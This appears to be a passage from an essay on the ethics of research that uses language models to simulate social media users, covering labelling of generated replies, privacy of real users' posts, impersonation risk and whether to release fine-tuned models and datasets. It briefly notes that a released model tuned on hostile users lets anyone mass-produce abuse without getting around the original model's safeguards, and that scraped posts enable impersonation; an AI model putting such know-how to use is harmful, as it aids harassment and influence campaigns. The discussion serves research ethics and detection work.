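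Every generated reply should carry its own label giving the model and date, because a description in a separate file gets lost when someone copies part of the dataset. Without labels, another team could mistake the replies for real opinions or use them to train a model of human commenters. When a model replies in the role of a real user, the label should also make clear that the user did not say it.

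Real users' histories need more care than invented personas. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the X users whose posts they used had not explicitly consented to having a model replicate their way of communicating. The biographies they compiled cover each person's beliefs and opponents, as well as age, location and education where the posts allow a guess. Even if nobody generated a reply from it, a file of such biographies could expose someone's politics to an employer or give a harasser a list of targets. European data protection law gives political opinions extra protection, with exceptions for research and for opinions that people have clearly made public themselves.

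A team can reduce these risks by deleting the biographies after the experiment, reporting only group results and publishing post identifiers instead of the posts. When an author deletes a post, it then disappears from the dataset too. But this means the dataset shrinks over time, so other researchers can't repeat the study exactly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose this approach, but their case was easier because they studied public channels and collected nothing about individual subscribers.

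In their misuse statement, Schwager and colleagues also warn that an operator could imitate people by scraping their public posts, without breaking into their accounts. They find it particularly worrying that a fine-tuned model does well with only five to ten examples from a user. But fine-tuning mainly taught the model how people on X reply, so it helps less with impersonating a particular person than they imply. It is more useful for inventing a crowd, because the operator doesn't need any real person's past posts.

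### What to publish

The hardest release decisions concern models tuned to imitate hostile users. One of the models that Buitrago López and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, probably wrote more hate speech than the real readers did. Anyone who downloads such a model can produce abuse in bulk without having to get around the original model's safeguards.

Withholding a fine-tuned model wouldn't stop a capable influence operation from training its own. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single graphics processor, which such an operation could afford. But harassment doesn't require that skill, and many people who would use a finished model wouldn't train one. It therefore makes sense to keep the model private by default and share it with researchers who explain why they need it. The case for withholding is stronger if the training data came from identifiable people,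 because the model may repeat parts of their posts.

The case for openness is that defenders need the same material as attackers. Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues describe in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* how platforms' strict data-sharing rules have left researchers without common benchmarks, and propose generating artificial campaigns to fill the gap. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study risks in the EU. But platforms rarely know for certain which comments a model wrote, information that generated campaigns include.

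A dataset of labelled comments also helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers mostly lack convincing accounts and an audience, which such a dataset doesn't provide. Defenders need thousands of labelled examples, from several models and in several languages, to find out whether a detector works and whom it wrongly flags. This argument doesn't apply to biographies of real users, which would give attackers something new.

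Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their labels, detection code and evaluation scripts but withheld the campaign texts and the prompts. Other teams can check the published results, but they can't use the same campaigns to test new methods of comparing wording or meaning. Since the stories are fictional, sharing the texts with researchers who agree not to post them would allow such tests and add little risk.
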